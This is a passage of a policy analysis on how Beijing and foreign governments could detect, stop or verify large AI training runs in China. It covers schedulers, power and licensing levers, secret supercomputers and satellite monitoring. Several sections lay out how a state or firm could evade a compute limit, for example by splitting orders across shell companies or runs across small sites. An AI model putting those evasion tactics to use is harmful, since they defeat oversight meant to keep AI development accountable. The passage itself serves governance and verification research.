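The telecoms' scheduling systems can reveal more about each job, because a customer has to describe it before the software can assign it to a site. Zhang Huawei, who manages China Mobile's scheduling product, told People's Daily that tasks should go to sites according to their urgency, budget and the type of chip they need. China Mobile's Hubei branch is building a provincial version around 27 city data centres and 42 computing nodes, some unfinished, and wants to add other owners' idle machines. China Telecom reports that the new version of Xirang uses 16 algorithms to allocate chips, network capacity and models together.

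A telecom could use such a system to enforce a limit on training. It could multiply the number of chips requested for a job by the length of time requested, and hold any job above a threshold until an official approved it. The check would also work on private machines if the job was submitted through the telecom's software.

A rule in Xirang's scheduler probably wouldn't catch the largest training runs. A developer that wants 10,000 chips for three months is more likely to lease a whole cluster and manage the work with its own software. Xirang might then record a customer and a number of chips, with no description of the training. The rule would mostly catch customers who submit jobs one at a time, and few of them would be near a limit.

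China also has many schedulers. 中国信通院's *算力互联网体系架构研究报告（2025年）* (2026), from the research institute under the industry ministry, describes separate local computing networks, some built by telecoms for particular industries and others by cities or provinces. According to the report, users still struggle to find compute elsewhere and move their work onto it. More than 20 scheduling organisations had joined the Pengcheng platform by late August, but Zhang said that people in the field had not yet agreed whether China needs a single scheduling authority. Until it has one, a developer that Xirang turned away could try a city platform or a private cloud.

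### Finding out who is behind a run

The industry ministry's 2025 plan would give computing resources identifiers in a single national format, showing each resource's owner, industry, location, type and specification. The ministry wanted the standards and rules largely in place by 2026, and nearly all public compute connected in a standard way by 2028.

*国家算力互联互通节点建设方案*, a construction plan for the system, posted by Shanghai's government, sets out how a provider joins. The provider registers with a regional node, a local centre for trading and scheduling compute. It receives a unique code for its resources, files that code with the national node, and can then sell through the network. Companies may build the trading and scheduling parts of a regional node, but the local communications regulator builds the identifier system and the operations monitoring system. The monitoring system is meant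 to collect real-time information from machines, platforms, schedulers and the applications that run on them. If it works as planned, it could give regulators more information about a job than Xiamen's specification does, at least for work that passes through a node. The ministry had approved 17 regional nodes by September 2026.

An identifier shows who owns a machine, but the owner may not know who is using it. Suppose a private data-centre operator rents chips to China Mobile, which leases them to a reseller, which rents them to a start-up. The operator would report China Mobile as its customer, and investigators would have to ask each company in turn who its customer was. All the companies are in China and have to keep contracts, and a reseller must register before it can sell through a node, so the search might take days or weeks. That would often be quick enough to find the user before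 a 90-day training run ended.

A developer could make the search slower by splitting its order. Four shell companies that each leased 1,250 H100s in the same building would look like four medium-sized customers. Xiamen's data might reveal the split, because chips working on one training run tend to speed up, pause and fail together, and four unrelated customers would be unlikely to have matching charts. But somebody would have to look for that pattern, and the city wants the data for allocating compute. Its 13 codes for customers' activities range from smart transport to smart industrial parks, and none covers building a general-purpose model.

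The telecoms' contracts and schedulers would not help Beijing detect a training run by one of the biggest private companies, such as Alibaba, on its own chips in its own data centre. Beijing would only need to know that the run was happening, since there would be no customer to trace.

### Stopping it

Most of Beijing's levers work on private companies, and some of the strongest have little to do with who owns the chips.

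| Lever | Who controls it | Does it reach private firms? | Effect on a run already under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project and energy approval | Local and central officials | Yes | None |
| Electricity | State grid companies and generators | Yes, unless they generate their own | Stops it quickly |
| Data-centre licence | Industry ministry and its local offices | Those that sell data-centre services | Indirect |
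| Network lines | State telecoms | Yes | Disrupts it, but may not stop it |
| Chip purchases | Several regulators | Yes | None, unless officials remove the chips |
| Appointment of executives | Communist Party | No | An order can stop it at a state site |

Data centres need **approval** before they are built. In its 2025 rules for AI computing centres, Shanghai's industry commission, 上海市经济信息化委 (2025), requires applicants to state the site, scale, purpose, technical design, energy use and intended customers. The rules also cover evaluation and monitoring after construction. At national level, under the ministry's plan for 2026 to 2030, new large computing sites should keep their power usage effectiveness (total electricity divided by the electricity their computers use) below 1.2, according to China Daily's *Connecting nation's computing networks* (2026). At 1.2, a site uses one unit of electricity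 on cooling and other overheads for every five its computers use.

These requirements would give Beijing a list of planned clusters and a chance to block some. They are much less useful for a building that already has permission, because the operator can increase the site's capacity to train models without using more electricity by replacing old chips with faster ones.

**Cutting electricity** is the most direct way to stop a run. A 90-day run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need about 5 MW on H100s, including cooling, and perhaps three times that on less efficient chips. Cutting power to a whole 100 MW campus to stop one tenant would hurt the others, so the grid company would want the landlord to switch off a single hall. If the landlord is a state telecom, Beijing can order this directly. A private landlord would probably comply too, since it could lose power to the entire site if it refused.

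Data centres that get their power directly from a plant, rather than through the main grid, may complicate this. In May 2026 a 500 MW solar plant opened in Zhongwei, in the Ningxia hub, and an engineer on the project told People's Daily that it feeds a data centre directly. The plant should generate 970 million kWh a year, an average of about 110 MW, enough for roughly 79,000 H100s. It belongs to China Datang, a state-owned power company, so Beijing would order Datang, instead of the grid operator, to cut the power. A private company with its own solar panels and batteries would be harder to cut off. China's cabinet wants more of these direct connections to renewable power, mainly to supply data centres cheaply and cleanly.

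Cutting the power leaves the developer with most of its work. Developers regularly save copies of the model's weights during training, called checkpoints, so they can recover from faults. A company that lost power in week eight could load the last checkpoint on another cluster and carry on. To end the run for good, officials would have to seize or delete the checkpoints, or stop anyone else from renting the company enough chips.

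China's ban on cryptocurrency mining in 2021 is the nearest precedent for shutting down private computing on this scale. Provinces ordered mines to close and power companies to stop supplying them. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China's share of the world's bitcoin mining fell to zero in July and August 2021, then returned to about 22% in September. The centre concluded that miners had probably kept going in secret and hidden their locations behind foreign internet addresses. Large AI sites should be easier to find, because a training cluster can't easily be split into small sheds in different counties as a mine can. The case still suggests that Beijing can close the visible part of an industry in weeks but miss much of what remains.

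**Licences** give Beijing leverage over companies that sell data-centre services, which need one under China's telecommunications regulations. The threat of losing its licence would worry a private data-centre operator, because its whole business depends on it. But revoking the licence is a poor way to stop one customer's training run, because it takes time and harms every other customer. A company that runs machines only for itself doesn't sell the service, so it doesn't need the licence.

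**Network lines** mostly belong to the state telecoms, even when someone else owns the chips they connect. Once a training run has its data, it can continue without these lines, so cutting them would mainly lock out engineers who manage the run from another city and prevent anyone from sending the finished model out over the network.

**Chip purchases** determine who can attempt a large training run next year, and regulators have restricted them at private companies. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, had told firms including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator didn't need to own any part of the companies to intervene. Limits on purchases wouldn't affect chips already installed or catch smuggled ones.

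**Appointments** are the only lever in the table that depends on state ownership. The Party can dismiss the chairman of China Mobile but has no formal power to dismiss the head of ByteDance. It would rarely need to dismiss a telecom executive, since these executives depend on the Party for their next job. The head of a county computing centre, though, owes the job to local officials.

State ownership therefore adds less to Beijing's power to stop a training run than one might expect. It mainly makes a shutdown faster and more precise. A state telecom can switch off a single hall after a phone call, while a private owner might argue, ask for a written order or stall for a few days. Such a delay would rarely determine whether a three-month run finished.

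### The order to remove foreign chips

In November 2025 Reuters reported, in *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres, sources say*, that the Chinese government had told new data centre projects with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Regulators had ordered sites less than 30% complete to remove installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and would decide on projects further along case by case.

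The order resembles a training limit in some ways. It came from the central government, went against what many operators wanted (Nvidia's chips were faster and had better software) and applied to equipment that officials could count. It also covered private companies that had taken state money. Reuters reported that some projects had stopped before construction began, including one in the north-west that had planned to use Nvidia chips. That is a sign of real compliance, since somebody abandoned or at least postponed a project.

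It is a weak sign, though. Reuters relied on unnamed sources, gave no count of chips removed, and couldn't establish how many projects the order affected or whether it applied to the whole country. The 30% threshold also let Beijing avoid the hardest cases. A site that is a quarter built can change its order at moderate cost, while a finished one would have to scrap working machines and disappoint customers, and officials had kept the option of exempting finished sites. A training limit would be harder to enforce because it would apply to finished clusters with paying customers, and officials couldn't detect forbidden training by looking for a foreign label on the hardware.

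In its specification from the same month, Xiamen asks centres to report separately how much Chinese and Nvidia compute each customer uses. The city could use this data to check compliance with a ban on foreign chips without visiting the centres, as long as they reported truthfully. The request also suggests that Xiamen expected existing centres to keep using Nvidia chips for some time, which is consistent with an order aimed at new centres.

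### Local governments and empty data centres

Beijing's orders also have to pass through local governments, and their record with data centres is poor. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, many of them treated AI computing centres as a new kind of infrastructure project. Caiwei Chen reported in MIT Technology Review (*China built hundreds of AI data centers to catch the AI boom. Now many stand unused*, 2025) that companies and local governments announced more than 500 projects in 2023 and 2024, and that at least 150 of the new centres were running by the end of 2024. Chen cited two Chinese outlets which reported that up to 80% of the newly built computing resources were unused.

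"Up to 80%" is an upper limit from press reports, not an average. Reuters similarly reported utilisation of 20% to 30% in July 2025, and counted more than 100 cancelled projects in the previous 18 months, compared with 11 in 2023. Purple Mountain Laboratories, a research institute in Nanjing, published a white paper the next month. *DeepSeek行业大模型算力网加速应用生态白皮书* (侯, 张 and colleagues, 2025) listed the difficulty of using compute among the main obstacles to industrial AI, although the state had built a great deal of it for public use.

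By 2026 the telecoms were reporting that customers had taken up more than 90% of their AI compute. Fang Lei, the chairman of the cloud company DataCanvas, told China Securities Journal (2026) in June that high-performance compute was in short supply, but that most customers other than developers of foundation models (large general-purpose models) would struggle to use more than 20% of the chips they rented for a single purpose. Fang sells compute by the amount used, so he has an interest in making monthly rental look wasteful. Even so, his account fits the telecoms' figures, because customers can rent chips and leave them idle.

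Xiamen's specification defines a centre's overall "usage rate" as the share of its compute allocated to customers, which is easily confused with the share they actually use. A centre with 100 PFLOPS that rents out 50 reports 50%, even if the customers leave it idle. If a centre rented out 90% of its compute and customers used 20% of what they rented, it would report 90% while only 18% of its compute was in use.

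If a customer began a forbidden run on chips it had already rented, the centre's headline usage rate would not change. The customer's hourly usage figures would jump, but officials would see this only if they collected those figures and compared them over time, which they could not do through a national platform that received only the totals.

Managers of idle centres also have a motive to misreport. Chen's article described developers who had gone into the business for cheap land or subsidised electricity, with little interest in selling compute. Managers who have to justify a subsidy will want their centre to look busy, and may report demand that doesn't exist. A real training run might then hardly change the centre's reports.

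Local governments have kept paying for new capacity. On 31 December 2025 Quanzhou issued *泉州市支持人工智能产业发展若干措施*, under which the city pays anyone who builds at least 100 PFLOPS of new AI compute 5% of the investment, up to 2.5 million yuan. It also pays companies 30% of what they spend renting compute, up to 300,000 yuan a year. A centre of 100 PFLOPS is too small to worry about under most proposed ceilings. But the subsidies show that a city government was still encouraging construction months after the reports of empty centres, and the same officials would find it awkward to turn customers away.

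The Siming centre in Xiamen combines nearly all of these roles. A district government office developed it with China Mobile's local branch, and it accounts for over 2,200 of the city's 2,660 PFLOPS, including machines it has brought in from elsewhere. The city and district pay up to 60% of customers' computing costs. The centre could exceed a training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 15 days if it devoted all its compute to one run, assuming 16-bit precision, 35% utilisation and good enough links between the chips. The local officials who should report such a run helped to build the centre and would have subsidised the customer.

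The state telecoms also have a commercial reason to hesitate. China Telecom's revenue from intelligent computing rose 95% in the first half of 2026. DataCanvas charges 18 yuan for an hour of compute at 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations. At that price, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost roughly 160 million yuan. A large customer would surely negotiate a lower rate, but the sale would still matter to a provincial branch with a revenue target. The branch manager would have to weigh the sale against the chance that Beijing would find out and care.

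Beijing could rely less on these managers by checking their reports against records kept by others. The grid company knows how much electricity a centre draws and earns nothing extra by hiding a training run. If a centre claimed to be 90% busy for a year while using very little power, and its consumption then tripled and stayed level for three months, officials would have a reason to visit even if the centre's reports had never changed.

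## What the national supercomputing centres have hidden and shown

Foreign governments can't ask a Chinese grid company how much electricity a data centre uses, so to check a training limit they would depend partly on what China disclosed and what leaked. The national supercomputing centres have a long public record of disclosures and leaks. In 2021 China left two of the world's fastest computers off the international ranking, but outsiders learned about both within months. Outsiders still have no verified speed for either machine and know little about who uses them.

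### How outsiders learned about OceanLight and Tianhe-3

The TOP500 lists the world's fastest scientific computers and comes out every June and November. Owners enter voluntarily by submitting a score on Linpack, a test in which the computer solves a huge set of equations at 64-bit precision. An exascale machine reaches at least 1 EFLOPS at that precision.

China was open about its plan to build exascale supercomputers. In 2018 state media reported three prototypes, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China has more supercomputer power than any other country*. The Wuxi centre developed OceanLight, the Tianjin centre developed Tianhe-3, and the company Sugon built the third for the Shenzhen centre. TOP500's *China Reveals Third Exascale Prototype* reported that China hoped to finish at least one full-size machine by 2020.

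Secrecy about finished machines seems to have begun in 2019. Two Chinese systems provisionally entered the TOP500 list that year, at about 0.26 and 0.32 EFLOPS, but the entries disappeared before publication, according to Data Center Dynamics' *More details slip out about China's two secret exascale supercomputers* (2021). Either would have taken first place from Summit, an American machine that scored 0.149 EFLOPS.

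In March 2021 engineers ran Linpack on OceanLight. The reported score was 1.05 EFLOPS, out of a theoretical peak of 1.3. The trade publication The Next Platform heard about exascale results in April from a contact at a Chinese facility, who was unhappy that so much engineering would get no international recognition. It published the story in late October, after months of gathering details. Data Center Dynamics' *China may already have two exascale supercomputers* noted that the story relied on an anonymous source.

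Scientists who used the machine confirmed much of this in November. *Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes their simulation of a Google quantum processor on "the new Sunway supercomputer", researchers' name for OceanLight. Many of the team worked at the Wuxi centre. The paper gives the number of processors (107,520) and the speed reached, 4.4 EFLOPS in a mixture of 32-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. The team won the Gordon Bell Prize, the best-known award in supercomputing, and to compete for it they had to describe the machine that China had kept off the list.

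Tianhe-3 became known mainly through people with contacts in China. David Kahaner, who runs a programme tracking Asian technology, told a conference in November 2021 that it had scored 1.3 EFLOPS out of a peak of 1.7. He had heard this only two days earlier. Data Center Dynamics reported that work on the machine had finished at the end of October. Kahaner also said that the third machine, planned for Shenzhen in 2022, would probably be late.

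### What stayed hidden

Outsiders still disagree about where OceanLight is. The Next Platform's source put it at the Wuxi centre, but *New Sunway*, a set of technical notes on the machine, places it in "(maybe) Qingdao", about 500 kilometres to the north.

OceanLight's size is also slightly uncertain. The notes list three processor counts from different papers: 107,520, 107,250 and 107,136. One of these could be a typing error. *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (2025) gives a fourth count, 102,400, and a speed per processor of 13.8 trillion operations per second at 64-bit precision. Multiplying that speed by 107,520 processors gives a peak of about 1.49 EFLOPS, 14% more than the anonymous source had said. A September 2023 headline on The Next Platform's *Oceanlite* page gives nearly the same figure, 1.5 EFLOPS. Anyone with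 the scientific papers could therefore estimate OceanLight's speed fairly well.

Estimates for Tianhe-3 vary more. The first report gave it a peak of about 1.3 EFLOPS, Kahaner said 1.7, and Notebookcheck has reported a rumour of 2.05. The early test used an unfinished machine, which is an ordinary explanation for the first increase.

The biggest gap in what outsiders know is who else uses the machines. Scientists who publish reveal what they ran, but outsiders have no list of the other jobs. The Next Platform called the published work a cherry-picked set of applications. If a ministry had used a tenth of OceanLight's time for secret work, the prize papers would not show it.

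### American restrictions as a motive for silence

Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the TOP500, has said for years that Chinese researchers told him they weren't permitted to submit their machines. They wanted to avoid attention from the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth*.

In February 2015 the US Commerce Department put the national supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin on its Entity List, which requires exporters to get a licence before selling to the named organisations. It also listed the National University of Defense Technology, a military university that had used American chips to build the Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 supercomputers. American officials believed that these machines were used in "nuclear explosive activities", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of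 Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015).

In April 2021, weeks after the OceanLight test, the department listed the centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou for supporting military modernisation or weapons programmes. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) also covered three chip designers, including Phytium, which designed Tianhe-3's processors. Officials would normally refuse licences for all seven organisations. Together, the two rules covered seven centres, half the number Hanso counted in 2023.

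Restrictions on a supplier could delay a whole machine. The Shenzhen computer was supposed to use processors that Sugon's partner made under licence from the American company AMD, but the United States restricted the Chinese side of that venture in 2019. Publishing a score would have drawn attention to the companies behind OceanLight and Tianhe-3 while their suppliers could still be cut off.

Restrictions don't fully explain the silence, though. A Chinese machine led the TOP500 as late as 2017, two years after the first round. The Wuxi scientists also named OceanLight's processor in their paper seven months after the second round, which seems unlikely if they were trying to protect its makers. The Next Platform suggested another motive, that China would have held first place only briefly because the American machine Frontier was about to overtake both Chinese computers. National laboratory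 leaders in the United States, Japan and Europe told the publication that they thought the decision was political, but none gave a confirmed reason.

If the fear of sanctions did matter, China might leave a data centre off a declaration under a training limit to protect the company that supplied its chips, even if nobody there was training a forbidden model. Other governments would have trouble telling this apart from cheating.

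### LineShine and the return to the ranking

In June 2026 China entered a new machine, LineShine, in the TOP500 list and took first place. It scored 2.198 EFLOPS on Linpack, about 80% of its theoretical peak, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). The previous leader, El Capitan in California, scored 1.809 EFLOPS. LineShine draws about 42 MW and belongs to the Shenzhen centre, whose earlier project had stalled.

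Specialists could have anticipated LineShine's entry into the ranking. The flame-simulation paper of August 2025 had already described a 256-node "LS pilot system", a small fraction of the full machine's size, with the same LX2 processor. The Shenzhen centre unveiled LineShine in April 2026, according to *Extreme-Scale Atomistic Simulation of Real-Temperature Magnetic Skyrmion Dynamics by Coupled Spin-Lattice Modeling* (2026), and the machine entered the ranking two months later.

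*Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) describes the processor, memory and network in detail, but notes that China did not disclose the processor's maker or manufacturing process. One research firm has attributed the processor to Huawei. Tom's Hardware suggests that China felt free to submit LineShine because its parts are domestic, which leaves the United States little to cut off. That makes sense, but China never submitted OceanLight, which also used Chinese-designed processors.

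China has not since filled the gaps in its disclosures. According to TOP500 (2026), LineShine kept first place in November 2026, and the organisers received no entry for another big Chinese system. The Associated Press' *For the first time since 2017, it's China, not the U.S* (2026) counted five publicly verified exascale computers worldwide, of which only LineShine was Chinese.

### Why the fastest machine is not the best for AI

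LineShine runs entirely on general-purpose processors (CPUs). Each LX2 processor has circuits for multiplying matrices and performs 60.3 trillion operations per second at 64 bits and 241.2 trillion at 16 bits, four times as many. AI accelerators typically gain far more from lower precision because their designers devote most of the chip to low-precision arithmetic.

The difference appears on HPL-MxP, a version of the Linpack test that does much of its calculation at low precision and so resembles AI training more closely. LineShine came fourth with 7.92 EFLOPS, behind the American machines El Capitan (16.7), Aurora (11.6) and Frontier (11.4).

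Another Chinese computer shows how misleading the TOP500 ranking can be. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how models of the forces between atoms were trained on LineShine and on a machine called the China New-generation Intelligent Supercomputer, or CNIS. The CNIS has 45,056 accelerators, each capable of 32.7 trillion operations per second at 64 bits and 470 trillion at 16 bits. Its peak at 64 bits is about 1.5 EFLOPS, well below LineShine's 2.7, but at 16 bits it reaches 21.2, nearly twice LineShine's 10.9. The CNIS is missing from the TOP500's top ten, and the paper's description of its hardware gives no location or owner.

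China has been more open about Zhengzhou. In February 2026, the core node of the national supercomputing network there began trial operation with more than 30,000 Chinese-made AI accelerators. By 14 April it had 60,000, according to Xinhua's *China activates its largest scientific intelligent computing cluster* (2026). State media celebrated the cluster as a breakthrough, although the United States had put the city's supercomputing centre on the Entity List five years earlier. The announcement did not include the chip model or speed, so the compute estimate in the table assumes that each chip matches an accelerator in the CNIS.

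| Machine | 16-bit peak (EFLOPS) | H100s with the same peak | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP at 35% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OceanLight | 5.9 | about 6,000 | 56 days |
| LineShine | 10.9 | about 11,000 | 30 days |
| CNIS | 21.2 | about 21,400 | 16 days |
| Zhengzhou node (assumed chip speed) | 28.2 | about 28,500 | 12 days |

The times assume that all of a machine's chips can work efficiently on one training run. This is probably too optimistic for the two CPU machines. Zhou and colleagues' largest model ran at 35.5% of theoretical peak on the CNIS but only 24% on LineShine, at 32-bit precision. At 24%, LineShine would take about six weeks to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. OceanLight might do much worse, because each of its processors exchanges data with its memory at less than a tenth of the LX2's top rate.

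China hid machines that were modest by AI standards and advertised one that may be several times more useful for training. A foreign government that judged China's AI compute by which machines it kept secret would have focused on the wrong ones.

### The alleged theft from Tianjin

On 6 February 2026 an account called FlamingChina posted samples of data on Telegram and offered to sell the rest. Yee reported in CNN's *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China's supercomputers* that the data apparently came from the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin. CNN could not verify where the data came from, but several experts told its reporter that the leak looked genuine on an initial assessment.

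Those experts saw only samples, which appeared to include documents marked "secret" in Chinese, technical files, and animations and renderings of weapons such as bombs and missiles. Dakota Cary, a consultant at the security company SentinelOne, said the files were what he would expect from a supercomputing centre and reflected the range of its customers. According to CNN, the centre serves more than 6,000 clients, including science and defence agencies.

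The rest comes from the seller, or from someone claiming to be the hacker. The seller linked the data to China's main military aircraft maker, its civil airliner company and the National University of Defense Technology. The alleged hacker told Marc Hofer, a security researcher, that he or she had entered through a compromised remote-access service and copied 10 petabytes (10 million gigabytes) over about six months without being caught. No outsider has confirmed the route, the duration or the amount. Copying 10 petabytes in six months would require an average transfer rate of about 5 gigabits per second. Cary explained that spreading the transfer over many servers would make it harder to notice, but the total is still the claim that most needs proof.

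Evidence besides the seller's claims points to defence users at the Tianjin centre. American officials accused it of nuclear weapons work in 2015, CNN lists defence agencies among its clients, and the samples fit both accounts. Civilian scientists and weapons designers therefore appear to share one site. If a ministry trained a secret AI model there, the centre would have a real military reason to keep foreigners away from its records.

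The breach also suggests a risk for Beijing, because if an intruder could copy even a small part of what the seller claimed to have, a foreign intelligence service might find the job records of a forbidden run. Cary thought some interested governments might already have the data.

### Could a centre hide an AI cluster?

The press first reported on OceanLight about seven months after the machine's first test. A 90-day training run that began on the day of that test would have finished in June 2021, four months before that report. Intelligence agencies may have known sooner, as journalists did, but a government that relied on published sources would have learned of the run only after it was over.

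Both machines also became known partly because people wanted credit for them. Engineers complained about the silence, and scientists competed for a prize. Staff on a secret AI project could expect strict orders not to publish. They would also have less to boast about, since an AI cluster can use ordinary servers instead of a new processor.

A published paper may not help an inspector find the cluster it describes. *BaGuaLu-2* (Zhai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of training software on a model with just over a trillion parameters, using 12,288 accelerators. The system sustained 2.01 EFLOPS, enough to pass 10²⁵ FLOP in about 58 days. The researchers, most of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describe the chips' speed, memory and connections, but identify them only as "our vendor's GPU" and don't say where the cluster is or who owns it.

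A violator could use a smaller machine than those whose existence leaked. Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days would take 3.7 EFLOPS, less than two-thirds of OceanLight's peak. On H100s, the run would draw about an eighth of LineShine's power, which would also make the site harder to pick out in satellite images. OceanLight and Tianhe-3 are the machines that outsiders found, so nobody can tell from them what share of China's secret machines stays secret.

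China's absence from the TOP500 is weaker evidence of how it would behave under a treaty. Entry was voluntary, so China broke no promise by withholding scores, as it would by leaving a site off a required declaration. Microsoft's Eagle was the only cloud company's machine in the June 2026 top ten, so American companies evidently leave large AI clusters off the list too.

A national centre might not need a secret cluster to hide a large training run. LineShine could pass 10²⁵ FLOP in about six weeks at the efficiency Zhou and colleagues measured, and its place in the ranking doesn't show what it is running.

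## What outsiders can detect without entering

A foreign government could probably detect a new Chinese data centre big enough to break a high training limit. It would struggle to find a few thousand chips in an existing building, which would be enough to break a low limit. Its evidence would come from satellite images, estimates of how many chips China has bought and made, and documents that Chinese companies and officials publish. State ownership hardly affects the images, but it makes the chip counts less reliable, because state buyers favour Chinese chips that no foreign company has sold. It also makes the documents easier to withdraw, because Beijing can tell its own companies what to publish.

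### Satellite images

Analysts look for a data centre's equipment, because its architecture is a poor guide to what is inside. Huawei's largest data centre, in Guizhou, looks like a European town with a clock tower and an arched bridge, according to The Star's *China goes rural with data centres in quest to power AI* (2026). Epoch AI searches for cooling units on or around the buildings, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Chinese operators often enclose the substation in a plain rectangular building, but the cables coming out are still visible.

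Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment gives a rough idea of how much computing a site can do. Epoch AI counts the cooling units and their fans, estimates how much heat they can remove, and works backwards:

computers' power = heat removed per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

number of chips = computers' power ÷ power per chip, including its share of servers and networking

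Analysts can estimate a data centre's power use fairly well from its cooling capacity, with an allowance for heat from lights and power supplies. For one Google building in Nebraska, Epoch AI estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit. It reckons that 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. Estimating computing capacity from power is less reliable, because the analyst usually has to infer which chips are inside.

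Epoch AI has used this method on several Chinese sites. *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026), *Huawei Horinger* (2026) and *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026) describe three in the north.

| Site | Owner of the chips | Chips Epoch AI assumes | Computers' power | H100-equivalents | Power per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ulanqab | Possibly ByteDance | Huawei Ascend 910C | 221 MW | 123,000 | 1.8 kW |
| Horinger | Huawei | Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | 170 MW | 81,000 | 2.1 kW |
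| Zhangbei | Alibaba | Nvidia H20 | 169 MW | 32,000 | 5.3 kW |

Horinger and Zhangbei draw almost the same power, but Epoch AI estimates that Horinger has about two and a half times the compute, only because it thinks the two sites use different chips. If Alibaba had quietly filled Zhangbei with Huawei's chips, the buildings and fans could look the same while the site's true compute was around 80,000 H100-equivalents.

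Overhead images are better at showing when a site will be ready. Builders began clearing land at Ulanqab in March 2024, and the first building was running by July 2025. At Horinger the same process took 20 months. A foreign government that photographed northern China regularly would therefore have more than a year's notice of a new site, whereas a training run might last three months. Converting an old site can be visible too. Alibaba spent over a year fitting new chillers to existing buildings at Zhangbei, and Epoch AI followed the work in overhead images.

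Analysts can also tell whether a building is in use. Many satellites record each colour at a slightly different moment, so a spinning fan leaves coloured smears in the picture. At Horinger, these smears and the cars parked outside indicated that a building had begun operating. Water vapour over cooling towers is another sign. At Zhangbei, a December 2025 image showed snow in some of the chillers' fan holes, according to Epoch AI data republished by Globaia (2026). Warm air from a working chiller would have melted the snow.

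A warm roof in a thermal image shows that a data centre's machines are switched on, but not whether they are training a model or running one. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones, but a foreign government could hardly fly drones over Inner Mongolia without permission. Satellites can also take thermal images, though often coarse ones. The American satellite Landsat 8 has a resolution of 100 metres and HotSat-2, a newer commercial satellite, has one of 3.5 metres, according to Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser's *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026).

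Images also cannot show who is using the chips. VNET, a private data-centre company, built the Ulanqab campus. Epoch AI guesses that ByteDance owns and uses the chips there, but labels this speculative. The evidence that the campus handles training came from VNET. The images would be equally informative if China Telecom were the landlord instead.

Public researchers have examined only a small part of China this way. Epoch AI estimated in December 2026 that its database covered 46% of the world's AI compute, with a range of 30% to 79%, but most of the sites in it are American. Globaia's *The Build-out* notes that only three of the 86 sites in an earlier version of the database were Chinese. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the count of verified Chinese clusters as a minimum and leaves China out of its chart of planned clusters for lack of information.

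This is partly because of what people have looked for. Epoch AI usually starts with a news report, a company announcement or a permit, then finds the site in satellite images. An intelligence agency could search whole provinces without waiting for a tip, and it would have to do so to find a state-owned site that nobody had announced.

### The power a hidden cluster would need

A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws about 150 MW, including its servers and network switches, according to Teague and colleagues. Ten thousand would draw roughly 14 MW, judging by an American site in Globaia's data where about 12,400 chips use 17 MW. Five thousand draw about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, according to Scher and Thiergart (2024) in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, who consider this too small to be a useful sign of a secret data centre.

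A 90-day training run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs about 5 MW on H100s. It would need about 8 MW on Huawei chips like those at Horinger, and about 20 MW on H20s like those at Zhangbei. With Epoch AI's usual margin of error, a power estimate for one of China Telecom's 100 MW campuses could fall anywhere between about 70 and 140 MW, which is too imprecise to reveal a secret cluster of 5 or 8 MW. The campus would also already have generators, a substation and cooling for ordinary servers, so their presence would not reveal the cluster either.

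Some newer AI chips need liquid cooling, which could make a data centre look different from the outside, but Scher and Thiergart expect a determined state to be able to disguise this. Some AI data centres also have no obvious outdoor cooling. According to Epoch AI, Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips without visible fans.

Hiding a violation would be much harder at the highest proposed ceiling, 10²⁷ FLOP. Finishing in 90 days would take about 370,000 H100s and more than 500 MW, or nearly 800 MW on chips like those at Horinger. Outsiders would soon notice a building site of that size, but it could be a declared one. Epoch AI projects that Ulanqab will reach 388,000 H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2027, so that campus alone might then exceed the ceiling in about three months. Satellite images would have revealed the campus years earlier,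 but other governments would still need a way to learn what it was computing.

A violator could also divide the work among smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart describe a run on 100,000 H100s split across 20 data centres of 5,000 chips each. They expect this kind of training to become practical at large scale, and argue that a cheating state could easily afford to pay 30% more for it. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 74 such sites, and more if splitting the work wasted time, so a great many managers would have to keep the secret. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about eight sites.

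Power use will also become a weaker clue over time. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the work chips do per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, a new cluster in two years would need only about 2.3 MW to do the work of a cluster that needs 6 MW today.

State telecoms could hide small clusters more easily because they own so many data centres, but Alibaba would have some of the same advantage. State ownership matters more at sites with a legitimate reason for secrecy. If an agreement required China to declare every data centre above 5 MW, the list would include buildings that run classified government networks, and Scher and Thiergart think governments would resist letting inspectors into those. They also cite an estimate that more than 80% of data-centre power has nothing to do with AI. A foreign government would have to pick out a few suspicious buildings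 from a very long list, and a ministry could refuse access to some of them even if it had no AI work to hide.

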